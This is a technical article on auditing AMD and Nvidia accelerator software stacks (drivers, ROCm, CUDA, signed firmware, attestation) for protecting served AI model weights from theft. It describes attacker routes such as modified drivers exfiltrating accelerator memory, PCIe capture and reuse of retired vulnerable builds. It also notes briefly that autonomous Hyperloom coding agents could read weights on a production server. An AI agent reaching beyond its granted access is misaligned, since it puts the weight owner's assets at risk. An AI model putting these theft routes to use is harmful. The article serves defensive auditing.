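# Auditing AMD's open accelerator software and Nvidia's partly closed software for the protection of served model weights

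## What protects served weights and what an audit can show

An AI model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that it learns in training and combines with each input to compute an answer. They contain most of what a company pays for in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model on other hardware. To answer users' requests, the company must load the weights onto servers that it owns or rents. While in use, these served weights are stored in the memory of accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia and AMD both make accelerators, usually called GPUs.

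The company therefore depends on the software around that memory. AMD publishes the source code of its Linux driver and most of ROCm, its collection of libraries. Nvidia publishes the Linux kernel portion of its driver but keeps its CUDA libraries closed. Both companies' chips also run internal programs that outsiders cannot read. An audit of either product line lists the software that the owner of the weights must trust and determines how much of that trust verification can replace. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the whole field, includes protecting weights in accelerator memory among its requirements for production systems.

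### The path from storage to accelerator memory

Weights on disk or in a cloud storage bucket are encrypted, so their protection depends on who can get the key. In the reference design in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a key management service holds the decryption key. The serving machine sends the service a signed report on the software it has loaded, together with a fresh public key. The service checks the report, encrypts the decryption key so that only this machine can open it, and sends it back. Anyone who can edit the service's policy for releasing the key can defeat this protection. In the whitepaper's example, an attacker who has taken over an administrator account on Amazon's cloud grants themselves decryption rights with a simple policy edit.

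Next, the serving program decrypts the weight file into host memory, the memory attached to the server's CPU. The serving program takes in requests and runs the model, and vLLM and SGLang are two open-source examples. The operating system can read the weights in host memory, and so can the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. Cohere's *Security Model* describes an infrastructure provider that can read anything in host memory unless further protection is in place.

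The libraries and the driver then copy the weights over PCIe, the bus that joins the CPU to the accelerators. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites an earlier attack, Hermes, that rebuilt a neural network without loss from recorded PCIe traffic alone.

The weights stay in the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory until the service stops, and every request reads them again. The chip needs the unencrypted values to multiply with. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, is not yet practical at the scale of AI inference. vLLM and PyTorch, a machine-learning library that many serving programs use, place weights in large contiguous blocks in a predictable order, so a thief can infer layer boundaries, tensor shapes and the parameters from a raw dump. Jain and colleagues wrote software that scrambles this layout. They present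 it as a way to make theft harder, not impossible, since an attacker who controls the host's operating system or the firmware can defeat it.

vLLM's *Sleep Mode*, which frees accelerator memory between jobs, can also copy the weights back into host memory. Its first level does this on both CUDA and ROCm. The HTTP endpoints that trigger it are available only when the server runs in development mode, and the documentation warns against exposing them to users. An auditor who checks host memory only at start-up would miss the copy.

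Confidential computing lets fewer parties read the weights along this path. In a confidential virtual machine, the CPU encrypts memory with keys that the host's operating system and hypervisor never hold. An accelerator that supports the scheme encrypts its PCIe traffic and blocks outside access to its memory. In the deployment described in NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the model files stay encrypted until attestation has verified the state of the hardware and software. After that, the weights are readable only in protected CPU and GPU memory.

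Served weights are probably unencrypted in the accelerator's memory and protected there by access controls. Jain and colleagues write that the bits stay in plaintext because encryption would slow every read, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe unencrypted data in the accelerator's private memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that the weights remain encrypted there, but they studied speed and state that they audited no security property. If the memory is unencrypted, the weights are only as safe as the firmware and circuits that enforce the access controls.

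Jain and colleagues say that most inference runs without confidential computing, which they estimate adds roughly 10 to 20% to latency. Asad and Grunseid measured a throughput loss of about 1 to 3% on a well-configured server, against 30 to 40% with stock serving software, so performance is now a weaker reason to go without confidential computing.

### The layers and their vocabulary

The serving program is an ordinary process. The user-space libraries it calls run inside that process, reserve accelerator memory and prepare the accelerator's work. A malicious or faulty library can therefore read whatever the serving program can read.

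Below them sits the kernel driver, the operating-system code that controls the accelerator for every process on the machine. Much of the separation between processes depends on it. *Core Driver Infrastructure*, the Linux documentation for AMD's driver, amdgpu, describes a separate virtual address space for each process, which maps the addresses a program uses to physical memory. The driver updates these maps through a copy engine on the chip. A wrong entry could let another user's process read the weights.

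NIST, the US standards institute, defines firmware as software that provides low-level control of a device's hardware (*How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?*, 2018). In an accelerator, firmware runs on small processors inside the chip and schedules work, manages power and handles commands from the driver. A firmware blob is firmware that the vendor ships only in binary form, without source code.

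Vendors protect firmware with digital signatures. The vendor uses a secret key to compute a signature from the file, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that the file has not changed since. The chip runs signed firmware only if the vendor's signature is valid. On AMD accelerators, the Platform Security Processor (PSP) makes this check and then keeps the firmware in a memory region that the driver cannot alter.

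The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that could expose the weights if it were faulty or malicious. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines it as the totality of protection mechanisms responsible for enforcing a security policy. Engineers like to keep it small because fewer lines of code should mean fewer flaws. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, accept size as a common measure but call it unreasonable to rank two designs by size alone. Code that writes page tables, for example, can matter more to security than a much larger amount of code that sets fan speeds.

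A signature shows that the vendor once approved a file, and old versions with known flaws keep their valid signatures. To learn which version is running, an auditor needs a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash that identifies a piece of software, taken as it loads. Attestation is a signed report in which a device states its identity and its measurements. *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference text on attestation by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a boot sequence in which code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then measures the operating-system kernel. A verifier compares the results with reference values, the hashes of approved versions. In one of the RFC's use cases, a manufacturer releases a machine-learning model, or the key to it, only to a device that passes.

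They also distinguish trust, which is one party's choice about another system, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of that system. Attestation identifies the code but does not establish whether the code deserved approval, so a careless list of approved versions can expose the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack in which the key service still accepts a retired program with a known vulnerability, so the attacker runs that program and exploits the vulnerability to reach the decrypted weights.

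### Four tests behind the word "auditable"

Outsiders can search published source code for flaws directly. Wang and Oswald note that much research on attacking GPUs has had to rely on reverse engineering, because vendors don't disclose details such as the structure of address-translation caches. Their survey lists AMD's drivers as open and Nvidia's as proprietary. The Nvidia classification is out of date for the kernel driver but still holds for CUDA.

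To build published source code, an auditor needs the compiler, the build scripts and any files that the vendor's own tools generate. If any of these is missing, the auditor may be able to read the code but not build a version to instrument and test. The build tools also need checking. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a 2016 demonstration that build utilities for protected programs came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have planted malware in them.

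Reading the published source and building it do not show that the running copy came from that source. An auditor also needs to link the source to a binary file, and that file to the copy in memory. A reproducible build provides the first link. It gives the same binary, bit for bit, whoever compiles it, so one party can publish the binary and others can compile the source themselves and compare. Every stage has to be reproducible, which according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic often means the program, the container image around it and the final package. Where that fails, they suggest tools that compare the binary with the source, which takes more work and gives less certainty. A measurement provides the second link, between the file and the copy in memory. If either link is missing, an auditor may have spent months on code that the server does not run.

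An owner who can replace a driver can fix a flaw without waiting for the vendor, or remove features that the service never uses. But an intruder who gains the owner's rights on the machine can also install a changed driver, and without attestation people outside may not notice. The owner can't change signed firmware in this way, even if the vendor publishes all its source code, because the chip runs only what the vendor has signed.

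Sources disagree about how much source code review a company needs. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the parties to a deployment do not need unrestricted access to each other's source code. They can agree on signed files, measured builds and a policy for releasing keys, and add source review or evidence of reproducible builds where the stakes are high. Pattern Labs and Anthropic hold that all parties must be able to audit the source of the program that handles the decrypted weights. They also cite a report by RAND, a research institute, whose two highest levels of weight security require the code inside the protected environment to be audited as well as signed. The main question is who vouches for an approved measurement. NVIDIA's arrangement works if the party that approved the build is trustworthy, but it gives the other parties no way to check that themselves.

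### Four attackers

Another tenant or process runs code on the same machine as the model, perhaps on the same accelerator, without special privileges. It can reach the weights only by exploiting a flaw in the isolation that the driver, firmware and hardware maintain.

An intruder who controls the serving software, for instance through a bug in the code that parses requests, has that software's access to the weights. NVIDIA says its confidential computing does not protect against vulnerable inference code.

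An operator with administrator rights on the host can read host memory and load a modified driver. Confidential computing exists mainly to protect against such an operator. Jain and colleagues cite an attack, TunnelS, in which a modified driver sent the contents of accelerator memory out through idle PCIe capacity without interrupting inference.

The vendor, or someone holding its signing keys, can produce firmware that every chip of a given model will run as genuine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe an attack in which an outsider alters code in the vendor's repository and the vendor unknowingly signs it.

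A fifth possibility is that someone attaches probes to the memory chips, but a software review does not cover that, and NVIDIA excludes physical attack from its guarantees. Jain and colleagues' defence is meant to protect against outsiders who obtain raw memory or bus traffic. It assumes that the accelerator's driver, firmware and runtime are trustworthy, whereas an audit has to examine them.

### An example server in two versions

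The example here is a server with eight accelerators that serves a private model, in an Nvidia version and an AMD version. The Nvidia version follows the machine that Asad and Grunseid tested, which has eight Blackwell B200 accelerators connected by NVLink and a host with two Intel Xeon processors. It runs the open version of Nvidia's kernel driver. Asad and Grunseid ran it with confidential computing both on and off. The AMD version has eight of AMD's Instinct data-centre accelerators and AMD server processors, and it runs vLLM on ROCm.

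Asad and Grunseid served models including MiniMax-M2.7, which has about 229 billion parameters. A private model of that size, stored at four bits per parameter, would take up roughly 115 gigabytes and fit in the 183 usable gigabytes of a single B200, although they spread theirs over four or eight for speed. At the roughly 10 gigabytes per second they measured over an encrypted PCIe link, the whole model would cross in about 12 seconds in either direction, so anyone who got the driver or the serving program to make an unauthorised copy would need little time on the machine.

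| Layer | AMD version | Nvidia version |
|---|---|---|
| Serving program | vLLM | vLLM or SGLang |
| User-space libraries | ROCm | CUDA |
| Kernel driver | amdgpu | open kernel modules, version 595.71.05 |
| Firmware | signed, including the PSP's | signed, including that of the GPU System Processor (GSP), which receives the driver's commands |
| Hardware | eight Instinct accelerators, AMD server CPUs | eight Blackwell B200 accelerators, two Intel Xeon 6767P CPUs |

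## Listing what must be trusted on an AMD server

An auditor of the AMD server can start with the kernel driver, amdgpu, because AMD develops it in public as part of the mainline Linux kernel, on which distributions such as Debian and Fedora base their own kernels. Its compute part, amdkfd, takes requests from ROCm, reserves accelerator memory for each process and creates the queues in which the process places its work. The Linux kernel documentation's *GPU Driver Documentation* also lists chapters on process isolation, links between accelerators and firmware flashing, so the driver does much more than pass commands. AMD's engineers post patches for new chips openly, often before the chips go on sale. Phoronix's *PSP 14.0 & Other New AMD Graphics IP Enablement Continues For Linux* covers one such batch, for the security processor of a then-unreleased Radeon generation.

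AMD keeps a second public copy of the driver in its ROCK-Kernel-Driver repository. A server may run the mainline driver or AMD's packaged version, and the two can differ, so an auditor should find out which one the server runs before reading the code.

### ROCm, component by component

AMD releases ROCm as separate components under separate licences. AMD's *ROCm licenses* lists about 65 of them, nearly all under terms that let anyone read, change and rebuild the code. Many are profilers, debuggers or media libraries that a serving machine does not need. The table shows the parts that matter for the example server, with the licence exceptions in the last two rows.

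| Part | Job when serving a model | Licence | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| amdgpu | controls the accelerator for all processes | GPL 2.0, with permissive terms on some files | AMD, within mainline Linux |
| ROCR-Runtime | reserves memory and submits work to the driver | University of Illinois/NCSA | AMD |
| HIP and its runtime | programming interface that the serving software calls | MIT | AMD |
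| Compiler | turns GPU programs into the accelerator's instructions | Apache | LLVM project, in a fork that AMD maintains |
| rocBLAS, hipBLASLt, MIOpen, Composable Kernel | multiply the weights with the inputs | MIT | AMD |
| RCCL | moves data between accelerators | custom | AMD, with code from Nvidia |
| AOCC CPU optimizations | none, unless someone builds the software with them | binary only | AMD |
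| Accelerator firmware | runs the chip's internal processors | binary only, no reverse engineering | AMD |

When vLLM loads a model, the weights pass through HIP and ROCR-Runtime to the accelerator, and a flaw in either could expose them. The compiler must also be trusted because it generates the instructions that the accelerator executes, and a malicious one could add a memory copy to a GPU program whose source looks harmless. EESSI, a project that distributes scientific software, describes AMD's compiler as a fork of LLVM, the open-source compiler project, so an auditor can compare it with LLVM and concentrate on AMD's changes.

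The mathematics libraries handle the weights on every request. In ROCm 10.0, hipBLASLt gained an optimizer that times different matrix-multiplication programs on the owner's machine and records which run fastest for a given model. According to AMD's *ROCm 10.0*, this exposes neither the weights nor any proprietary data to AMD or anyone else. Because the library is open, an owner can check that claim in the code.

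AMD periodically updates RCCL with source code from NCCL, Nvidia's equivalent library, so a flaw in the shared code could affect both the AMD and Nvidia servers. ROCm 10.0 moves the merged NCCL code from version 2.28.3 to 2.30.4. It also adds an interface that lets a GPU program start a network transfer without going through the CPU. This helps speed, but a monitor that runs on the CPU may not see such a transfer begin. An owner worried about weights leaving over the network has good reason to turn the feature off or to watch traffic at the network switch.

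Some of what ROCm 10.0 adds does not belong on a serving machine. Its new tools for AI coding assistants include Hyperloom, an open-source system in which software agents profile a model's inference code, change it and test the result without an engineer directing each round. AMD's licence list has no entry for Hyperloom. Hyperloom's agents could read anything the account running them can read, which on a production server could include the weights.

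AMD builds the release with TheRock, its open-source build system, and plans a new release about every six weeks, so a component list goes out of date quickly.

ROCm is mostly open, but AMD's *ROCm license* (2026), dated 3 March, lists two packages that AMD provides only in binary form. One is ROCprof Trace Decoder, a tool for analysing performance. A day later, Ferramentas Linux's *AMD Quietly Unlocks GPU Performance Analysis* (2026) reported that AMD had published its source under the MIT licence, so AMD's page is probably out of date. The other package is the set of CPU optimizations for AOCC, AMD's compiler for its CPUs. An auditor who wants a readable toolchain should build the serving software without these optimizations. AMD puts its proprietary packages in a separate subdirectory of its package server, which makes it fairly easy to check whether a machine has any installed.

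### How the accelerator starts

amdgpu cannot run the accelerator by itself. At start-up it reads firmware files from the server's disk and hands them to the PSP, the security processor on the accelerator. The code for this is in amdgpu_psp.c, a file by Huang (2016) that now covers many later generations of chip. A comment in the file gives the order:

1. The driver hands over a key database.
2. It hands over the system driver, a low-level program for the PSP.
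3. It hands over the trusted operating system, which runs on the PSP from then on.
4. It hands over the power-management firmware.
5. The PSP sets up the Trusted Memory Region, a protected area for firmware.
6. The driver hands over the firmware for the chip's other processors.
7. The PSP loads a further program of its own, which the code calls ASD, and then small trusted applications for jobs such as managing links between accelerators, handling hardware errors and protecting video from copying.

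The key database presumably holds the keys for checking later files, though the comment does not explain it. Between the system driver and the trusted operating system, the code can also load separate programs that the comment leaves out. These handle debugging, errors, key management and SPDM, a protocol that a device uses to prove its identity. The code loads each one only if the firmware package contains it and the chip supports it. An auditor should therefore list the files that a particular server loads and not rely on the comment.

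Once the trusted operating system is running, the driver sends it commands through a queue in memory. For each remaining firmware file, the driver sends the file's address, size and type code, then waits for the PSP to return a status code and the address where it placed the firmware.

The order also varies by chip. According to the comment, the power firmware must come before the protected region on a chip called Arcturus and all later ones, but the function below it enables that order only for certain PSP versions, which do not include 13.0.6, 13.0.12 or 13.0.14. For those three versions, the driver treats the region as existing from boot. It reserves no memory for the region, sends a set-up command with a size of zero and delivers the power firmware with the other files. On these chips, closed code has apparently chosen the region's position before amdgpu starts. The kernel documentation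 lists the hardware components of each product, so an auditor can look up an accelerator's PSP version there.

Customers who rent part of an accelerator see less of this process. A cloud operator can present one physical accelerator to several virtual machines as separate virtual functions. In these virtual machines, the driver skips the steps that start the PSP. On the three versions above, it also skips setting up the protected region, because the host's driver has already done so. The customer can read the code for those steps, but the host runs the operator's copy.

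The driver cannot leave the blobs out. Geerling's *Using AMD GPUs on Raspberry Pi without recompiling Linux* reproduces the log of a machine that lacked the PSP's main firmware file for a Radeon card. amdgpu could not find the file and failed to initialise the PSP.

The accelerator board also stores a firmware image in flash memory, and reinstalling Linux does not replace it. The Linux kernel documentation calls this image the IFWI and explains how to update it. An administrator writes the new image to a special file, reads from that file to start the update, and checks a second file until the update finishes. Huang's code enables this for PSP 13.0.12, except inside a virtual function. The auditor's list therefore needs to include this image as well as the files on disk, and to record who may update the image.

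The server's CPUs also have a security processor, the ASP. It is easy to confuse with the accelerator's because AMD used to call it the Platform Security Processor too, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMD-TEE (AMD's Trusted Execution Environment)*. The ASP belongs on the list if the service uses confidential virtual machines, because it manages their memory keys.

### What the PSP checks and what firmware can reach

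The PSP checks signatures in code that outsiders cannot read. The open driver function that passes each firmware file to the PSP fills in the file's address, size and type but does not verify the file. According to a comment elsewhere in the driver, ASD will fail to load if its version does not match the PSP's, so the PSP appears to check at least one version number as well as signatures. The driver's source does not show whether the PSP also refuses old firmware with known flaws.

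amdgpu does not always stop when the PSP reports a problem, either. According to another comment, some versions of the PSP's firmware return an error status when nothing has gone wrong. On a physical machine the driver therefore logs a warning and carries on, unless the PSP fails to answer in time. Inside a virtual function, a failed firmware load does stop it. An auditor who wants to know whether the PSP accepted every file should search the kernel log for these warnings, because a driver that has started successfully is not sufficient evidence.

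The chip itself checks firmware signatures, so rebuilding amdgpu does not let the owner load altered firmware. The owner can still choose among the AMD-signed versions that the PSP accepts.

It is harder to say what each piece of firmware can do to the weights. The driver has about seventy type codes for the files it passes to the PSP, though any one chip uses only some of them. The driver's source code does not state what memory each piece of firmware may read, so an auditor has to infer this from the firmware's job. The right-hand column below contains such inferences, not AMD's specification.

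| Firmware | Job | Access that the job implies |
|---|---|---|
| PSP operating system and drivers | checks and places other firmware; changes memory partitions and writes certain registers at the driver's request | probably all accelerator memory |
| SDMA | runs the copy engines, which also update the page tables | any memory that the driver can map |
| MEC | takes compute work from queues and starts it | the address space of every process with a queue |
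| MES, on chips that have it | decides which queues run and when | control over every queue, and possibly their memory |
| Power management | sets clocks and voltages | unclear, with no obvious need to read weights |
| Video and JPEG | decodes media | at least the memory of the process that requested decoding |

The copy-engine firmware deserves particular suspicion because it normally moves large blocks of memory, so a malicious version could copy the weights elsewhere without behaving unusually. The power firmware has no comparable reason to access the weights, but any limits on its access depend on circuits and closed code that the driver's source does not describe. It is safest for a first list to assume that any of these programs could read the weights. The auditor can remove a program from that category if AMD supplies evidence that it cannot.

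### The firmware licence

AMD distributes its firmware files through linux-firmware, the repository of blobs that accompanies the kernel. The rules in the Linux kernel's *Linux firmware* require vendors to submit their own firmware or take part in the submission, which gives an auditor some evidence of where a file came from. The rules also ask vendors to describe what changed, because the message attached to an update is often the only human-readable record. In December 2026 one AMD update was titled "DMCUB updates for various ASICs". DMCUB is a display controller, which a model server hardly needs, but a title this vague would tell an auditor very little about any component.

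AMD's licence for the amdgpu firmware files, which Debian reproduces, lets anyone install and redistribute copies, in binary form only. It limits AMD's total liability to ten US dollars and forbids reverse engineering, decompilation and disassembly. The firmware for some much older Radeon cards had a permissive licence with no ban on any of these. Fedora labels its current *amd-gpu-firmware* package as redistributable, with no modification permitted.

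Debian's copy carries copyright dates from 2009 to 2019, so an auditor should check the terms supplied with the files actually installed. If those terms match Debian's copy, a company that has a laboratory take apart the PSP's firmware would be breaking the licence, unless AMD agrees or local law provides an exception. A company with a large order may be able to negotiate that permission, but a small company or an independent researcher probably can't.

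### "No proprietary black boxes"

AMD's *Open. Powerful. Ready* (2026), a sales document for the Instinct accelerators, describes ROCm as open source with "no proprietary black boxes". The same passage describes ROCm as providing everything from low-level GPU drivers to AI frameworks.

This is nearly true of the software that runs on the server's CPUs. Source code is available for the driver, the runtime, HIP, the compiler and the libraries that multiply the weights. The remaining exception, the AOCC optimizations, is easy to avoid. AMD can defend the claim if "ROCm" means only this software.

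The sales document's claim of openness does not hold for the whole accelerator. By AMD's own description, the low-level driver will not start a modern GPU until it has loaded a set of closed programs, which AMD forbids its customers to disassemble. Several of these programs need access to the weights to work. Phoronix's *AMD Says They'll Be Open-Sourcing More Of Their GPU Software Stack* described the stack in 2024 as already rather open, with firmware and microcode as the main exception. A buyer who relies on the sales document could make the serious mistake of concluding that the firmware needs no separate review.

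### The dispute over the Micro Engine Scheduler

One AMD customer, Tiny Corp, has publicly tried to get the company to open part of the firmware. Tiny Corp is a small company led by George Hotz that develops the machine-learning library tinygrad and builds AI workstations from consumer graphics cards. In early 2024 it was testing AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX with ROCm and ran into faults that it associated with the Micro Engine Scheduler (MES), the firmware that schedules graphics and compute work on AMD's RDNA3 generation of cards. In a statement carried by TechPowerUp, Tiny Corp called the firmware "complex, undocumented, closed source, and signed".

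Tiny Corp said it could accept closed code for video copy protection but needed the scheduler and memory hierarchy management to be open. It also complained that AMD's packaged kernel driver, although open, was hard to rebuild and install. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, joined the public exchange in early March and said the team was working on the problem. Tom's Hardware's *AMD pushes forward with its Radeon stack open-sourcing plans* reports that in early April AMD promised to release documentation for MES towards the end of May and to follow it with source code for outside review.

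AMD released the documentation slightly early. Phoronix's *AMD Publishes Micro Engine Scheduler "MES" Firmware Documentation* describes a 54-page document that anyone could download without a confidentiality agreement. The document explains how the scheduler firmware works with the hardware that manages queues, and includes AMD's statement that it is not a programming guide. The source code still seemed to be in legal review then, and Harper, in *AMD responds to buggy AI software complaints, releases firmware documentation*, expected its release within weeks.

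AMD does not appear to have released the source since. Its licence list from March 2026 includes no MES component, and the driver still passes MES to the PSP as a binary. The document helped people trying to understand RDNA3 cards, but it covers neither the Instinct accelerators in the example server nor the firmware that checks other firmware. Even with the source, Tiny Corp would have needed AMD to sign any corrected version.

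### Tiny Corp's replacement driver

Harper reports that Tiny Corp's software bypassed the MES scheduler and most of MEC, the firmware that runs the compute queues, before AMD published the document. The company has since written its own driver, AM, which also replaces amdgpu.

tinygrad's *AM Driver* describes a driver that runs in user space, as part of the tinygrad program, and requires the administrator to unload amdgpu first. It attaches a single compute queue directly to MEC and a single queue to the copy engine, SDMA. With only one compute queue, it has little need for a scheduler. The application then needs neither ROCm nor amdgpu to send work to the GPU, and an auditor has far less host code to read.

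AM hardly shortens the list of firmware that must be trusted. It bypasses MES but still depends on MEC and SDMA, two of the programs that work closest to the weights. Its optional full reset reloads all firmware. The GPU still needs AMD's signed files, whichever driver loads them. Most of what AM removes is therefore open code that an auditor could already inspect, with MES as the main exception.

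AM also gives up some protection because it is part of the application. An attacker who takes over the serving program also takes over the driver, whereas amdgpu would have kept control of the accelerator in the operating system's kernel. For copying between GPUs and using the copy engine, tinygrad's instructions suggest a system without an IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of host memory a device can read or write. Without that limit, faulty or malicious firmware on the card could reach much more of the server's memory.

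That trade might suit a workstation that runs one model for one user. The example server cannot use AM, at least as tinygrad documents it, because the driver supports the RDNA3 and RDNA4 generations, while Instinct accelerators use a different design, CDNA.

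## Listing what must be trusted on an Nvidia server

Nvidia's Linux driver consists of five kernel modules, pieces of code that Linux loads into its kernel. The main one, nvidia.ko, controls the accelerators. nvidia-uvm.ko manages an address space that CPU and accelerator programs share, and nvidia-modeset.ko and nvidia-drm.ko mostly deal with displays. nvidia-peermem.ko lets a network adapter read and write accelerator memory directly. An owner who doesn't need this should leave the module unloaded, because weights copied out this way would bypass host memory, where a monitor might notice them.

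Nvidia's modules have the same power over the weights as amdgpu has on the AMD server. *GPUBreach* (2026), a paper on attacking Nvidia GPUs, treats anyone with the driver's capabilities as privileged because they can reach any accelerator memory.

### The open kernel modules

Nvidia first published source code for its GPU kernel modules in May 2022, with driver release 515. Armstrong (2024) writes in *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* that this version was aimed at data-centre GPUs and that support for gaming and workstation cards was still at the alpha stage. From release 560, in 2024, Nvidia's installers chose the open modules by default, though Nvidia still offered a proprietary version.

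According to the README that NVIDIA supplies with the driver, the proprietary and open modules come from the same source code. The proprietary modules support the Turing, Ampere, Ada and Hopper GPU generations. Blackwell and later chips work only with the open modules, so the example server must use them for its B200 accelerators. Confidential computing also requires the open modules, even on Hopper chips.

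Nvidia is removing the proprietary version of its kernel modules from its Linux packages. In NVIDIA's *615 release feedback & discussion*, a 2026 forum thread, a reply apparently from the company's packager announced that its RPM and Debian packages contain only the open modules from release 615 onwards. Older hardware must stay on release 580. Users in the thread complained that the README had not been updated. NVIDIA's *Kernel Modules*, part of the installation guide for the newer branch 620, mentions no proprietary version.

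An auditor can check whether a server uses Nvidia's open or proprietary kernel modules by running "modinfo nvidia". The licence line reads "Dual MIT/GPL" for the open modules and "NVIDIA" for the proprietary ones. This line is only a label inside the file, and Nvidia's installer normally supplies the open modules already compiled. To run their own build, owners remove the existing driver, install everything except the kernel modules, and compile the published source for exactly the same release.

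The source for release 555.58.02 has about 1.15 million lines of C, according to Debian's page, and some of it is for displays and chips that the example server lacks.

### The closed CUDA libraries

NVIDIA says the user-space components are identical whichever kernel modules the owner installs. *Open Source?* (cypherpunks2, 2025), a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, names three closed libraries among them: libcuda, through which programs reach the driver; libcudart, the CUDA runtime; and libnvidia-ml, which reports on the accelerators' state.

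The full driver installs many more packages. One user in the release 615 thread reported upgrading 46 packages on a Debian machine. Most were for graphics, video or desktop settings, which a language model server doesn't need. The list also included libnvidia-ptxjitcompiler, which compiles GPU programs as they load and belongs in the trusted computing base. Among the larger CUDA libraries, cuDNN, which contains neural network routines, is closed, but Nvidia publishes the source of NCCL, which moves data between accelerators.

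These libraries must still be trusted under confidential computing, because they run inside the confidential virtual machine along with the unencrypted weights. An owner can limit the damage from the outside, for example by blocking any outgoing network connection the serving process does not need.

A fix in release 615 shows how much Nvidia's closed code can change a program after an auditor has inspected it. On Blackwell GPUs, programs with at least two nested levels of divergence, where threads take different branches, could occasionally compute wrong results. Nvidia fixed this for programs that customers had already compiled. By default, the driver spends up to 15 seconds recompiling affected code when a program starts, then patches whatever is left. If an environment variable turns off recompilation, the driver only patches. The repair was sensible, but it means that a disassembled program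 file may not contain the instructions that the accelerator executes. AMD's runtime could make the same kind of change, but an auditor could find it in the source.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) had to work around the same closed code when they studied Nvidia's confidential computing on H100 accelerators in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They added tracing code to the open kernel modules to see which on-chip processor each operation went to. They could not do this with the CUDA runtime, so they loaded modified libraries alongside it and inferred its behaviour from the events captured. Observing a library during a test cannot rule out code that runs only under conditions the test did not produce.

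Nvidia has given little reason to expect it to open the libraries. In NVIDIA's forum exchange *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary*, which predates release 560, a company representative said they knew of no plans to publish other parts of the driver stack.

### How the GPU System Processor made publication possible

The GPU System Processor (GSP) is a small processor inside the accelerator. According to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, it takes over initialisation and management work that the driver traditionally did on the CPU. Its firmware comes with the driver and is stored in /lib/firmware/nvidia, in a directory named after the driver release.

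Nvidia was shipping this firmware before it published any of the modules' source. The 2021 blog post *NVIDIA GSP Firmware*, from threedots.ovh, describes a 34-megabyte file that let Nvidia move a significant portion of the driver onto the GPU. The main part of the driver, which Nvidia calls the Resource Manager, is split into CPU-RM on the host and GSP-RM on the GPU, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*.

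Gu and colleagues traced how GSP-RM starts on Hopper:

1. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP), another processor on the chip, goes through its own secure boot.
2. The kernel driver sends the FSP two signed files, a small first-stage program for the GSP and GSP-RM itself.
3. The FSP checks Nvidia's signatures and starts GSP-RM.
4. From then on the kernel driver controls much of the accelerator through remote procedure calls, messages that ask GSP-RM to carry out an operation and return the result.

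The proprietary modules can do the management work themselves or leave it to the GSP. The open modules always leave it to the GSP, so according to NVIDIA they cannot support GPUs older than Turing, the first generation with a GSP. Older cards still need the proprietary driver.

threedots.ovh draws the conclusion that matters for an audit. Once the GSP did the work, Nvidia could remove closed code from the host's kernel without publishing the code it had moved. cypherpunks2 adds that Nvidia could do this without revealing anything new about the chip's inner workings. Nvidia's own 2022 announcement, which TechPowerUp carried, credits the phased rollout of the GSP with making the data-centre modules ready for production. It does not mention secrecy. The technical explanation is convincing all the same, since the published modules cannot run without the firmware.

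This arrangement helps owners of weights because everything that Nvidia's driver runs in the host kernel now has published source, so an auditor can trace every request the driver makes to the accelerator. But the firmware that receives those requests still manages the accelerator, and a flaw or back door there could expose the weights just as one in the old driver could. The owner can't switch off the GSP either, because the setting that disables it has no effect in the open driver, according to cypherpunks2. Each driver update also brings new GSP firmware, so a list of approved firmware versions needs revising every time.

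Besides GSP-RM, the inventory includes the firmware on SEC2, a security processor in Hopper accelerators that appears to sign attestation reports and that the closed CUDA driver can use directly. Nvidia documents little about SEC2, so Gu and colleagues infer these roles from experiments and Nvidia's patents. The inventory also includes the VBIOS, the accelerator board's start-up firmware, which an attacker who controls the host may be able to replace with a different version. The inventory should record the VBIOS version separately, as it does for the flash image on AMD's boards.

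Some firmware is easy to miss because Nvidia publishes it among the source code. Phoronix reports that a script extracts several boot loaders in binary form from Nvidia's open repository, so not every file there is readable source.

### What 44 megabytes against 6.3 can show

threedots.ovh compared the compiled parts of the two drivers around release 515. The main proprietary object was 44 megabytes, and Nvidia's precompiled open equivalent was 6.3. The GSP firmware file was 39 megabytes. It is tempting to subtract 6.3 from 44, notice that the result is close to 39, and conclude that the missing code went into the firmware.

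The match is mostly a coincidence. The proprietary object supported GPUs older than Turing, could run every supported GPU without the GSP, and contained firmware for other on-chip processors. The open object needs much less of this. The firmware file is mostly data. According to the section headers that threedots.ovh printed, its main task has about 9.7 megabytes of executable code and about 29 megabytes of writable data. The file also supports several generations of GPU.

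The published object is much smaller than the closed one, and the closed GSP firmware contains more executable code than the entire main open object. This comparison is rough because the GSP uses a different instruction set from the host's CPU. The sizes also don't show which functions moved. To find that out, an auditor has to read the remote calls in the open modules and list the operations the driver requests from the firmware.

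The driver's display component, nvidia-modeset, was actually slightly larger in the open version, at 1.8 megabytes against 1.5.

### Source published in bulk

Nvidia develops its open GPU kernel modules internally and, according to its 2022 announcement, publishes a snapshot of the source with each new driver release. This shows in HardenedBSD's copy of the repository, *Nvidia Open Gpu Kernel Modules*, where nearly all the branches listed end in a commit titled only with a release number, such as 525.125.06.

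Outsiders can submit patches, and Nvidia may include an approved patch in a later release. An owner who wrote a security fix could therefore run it at once, but other customers would get it only after Nvidia had accepted and released it. Nvidia discourages minor patches, and its *CONTRIBUTING.md* rules out spelling corrections, comment edits and whitespace changes because every change to the code base carries "significant overhead".

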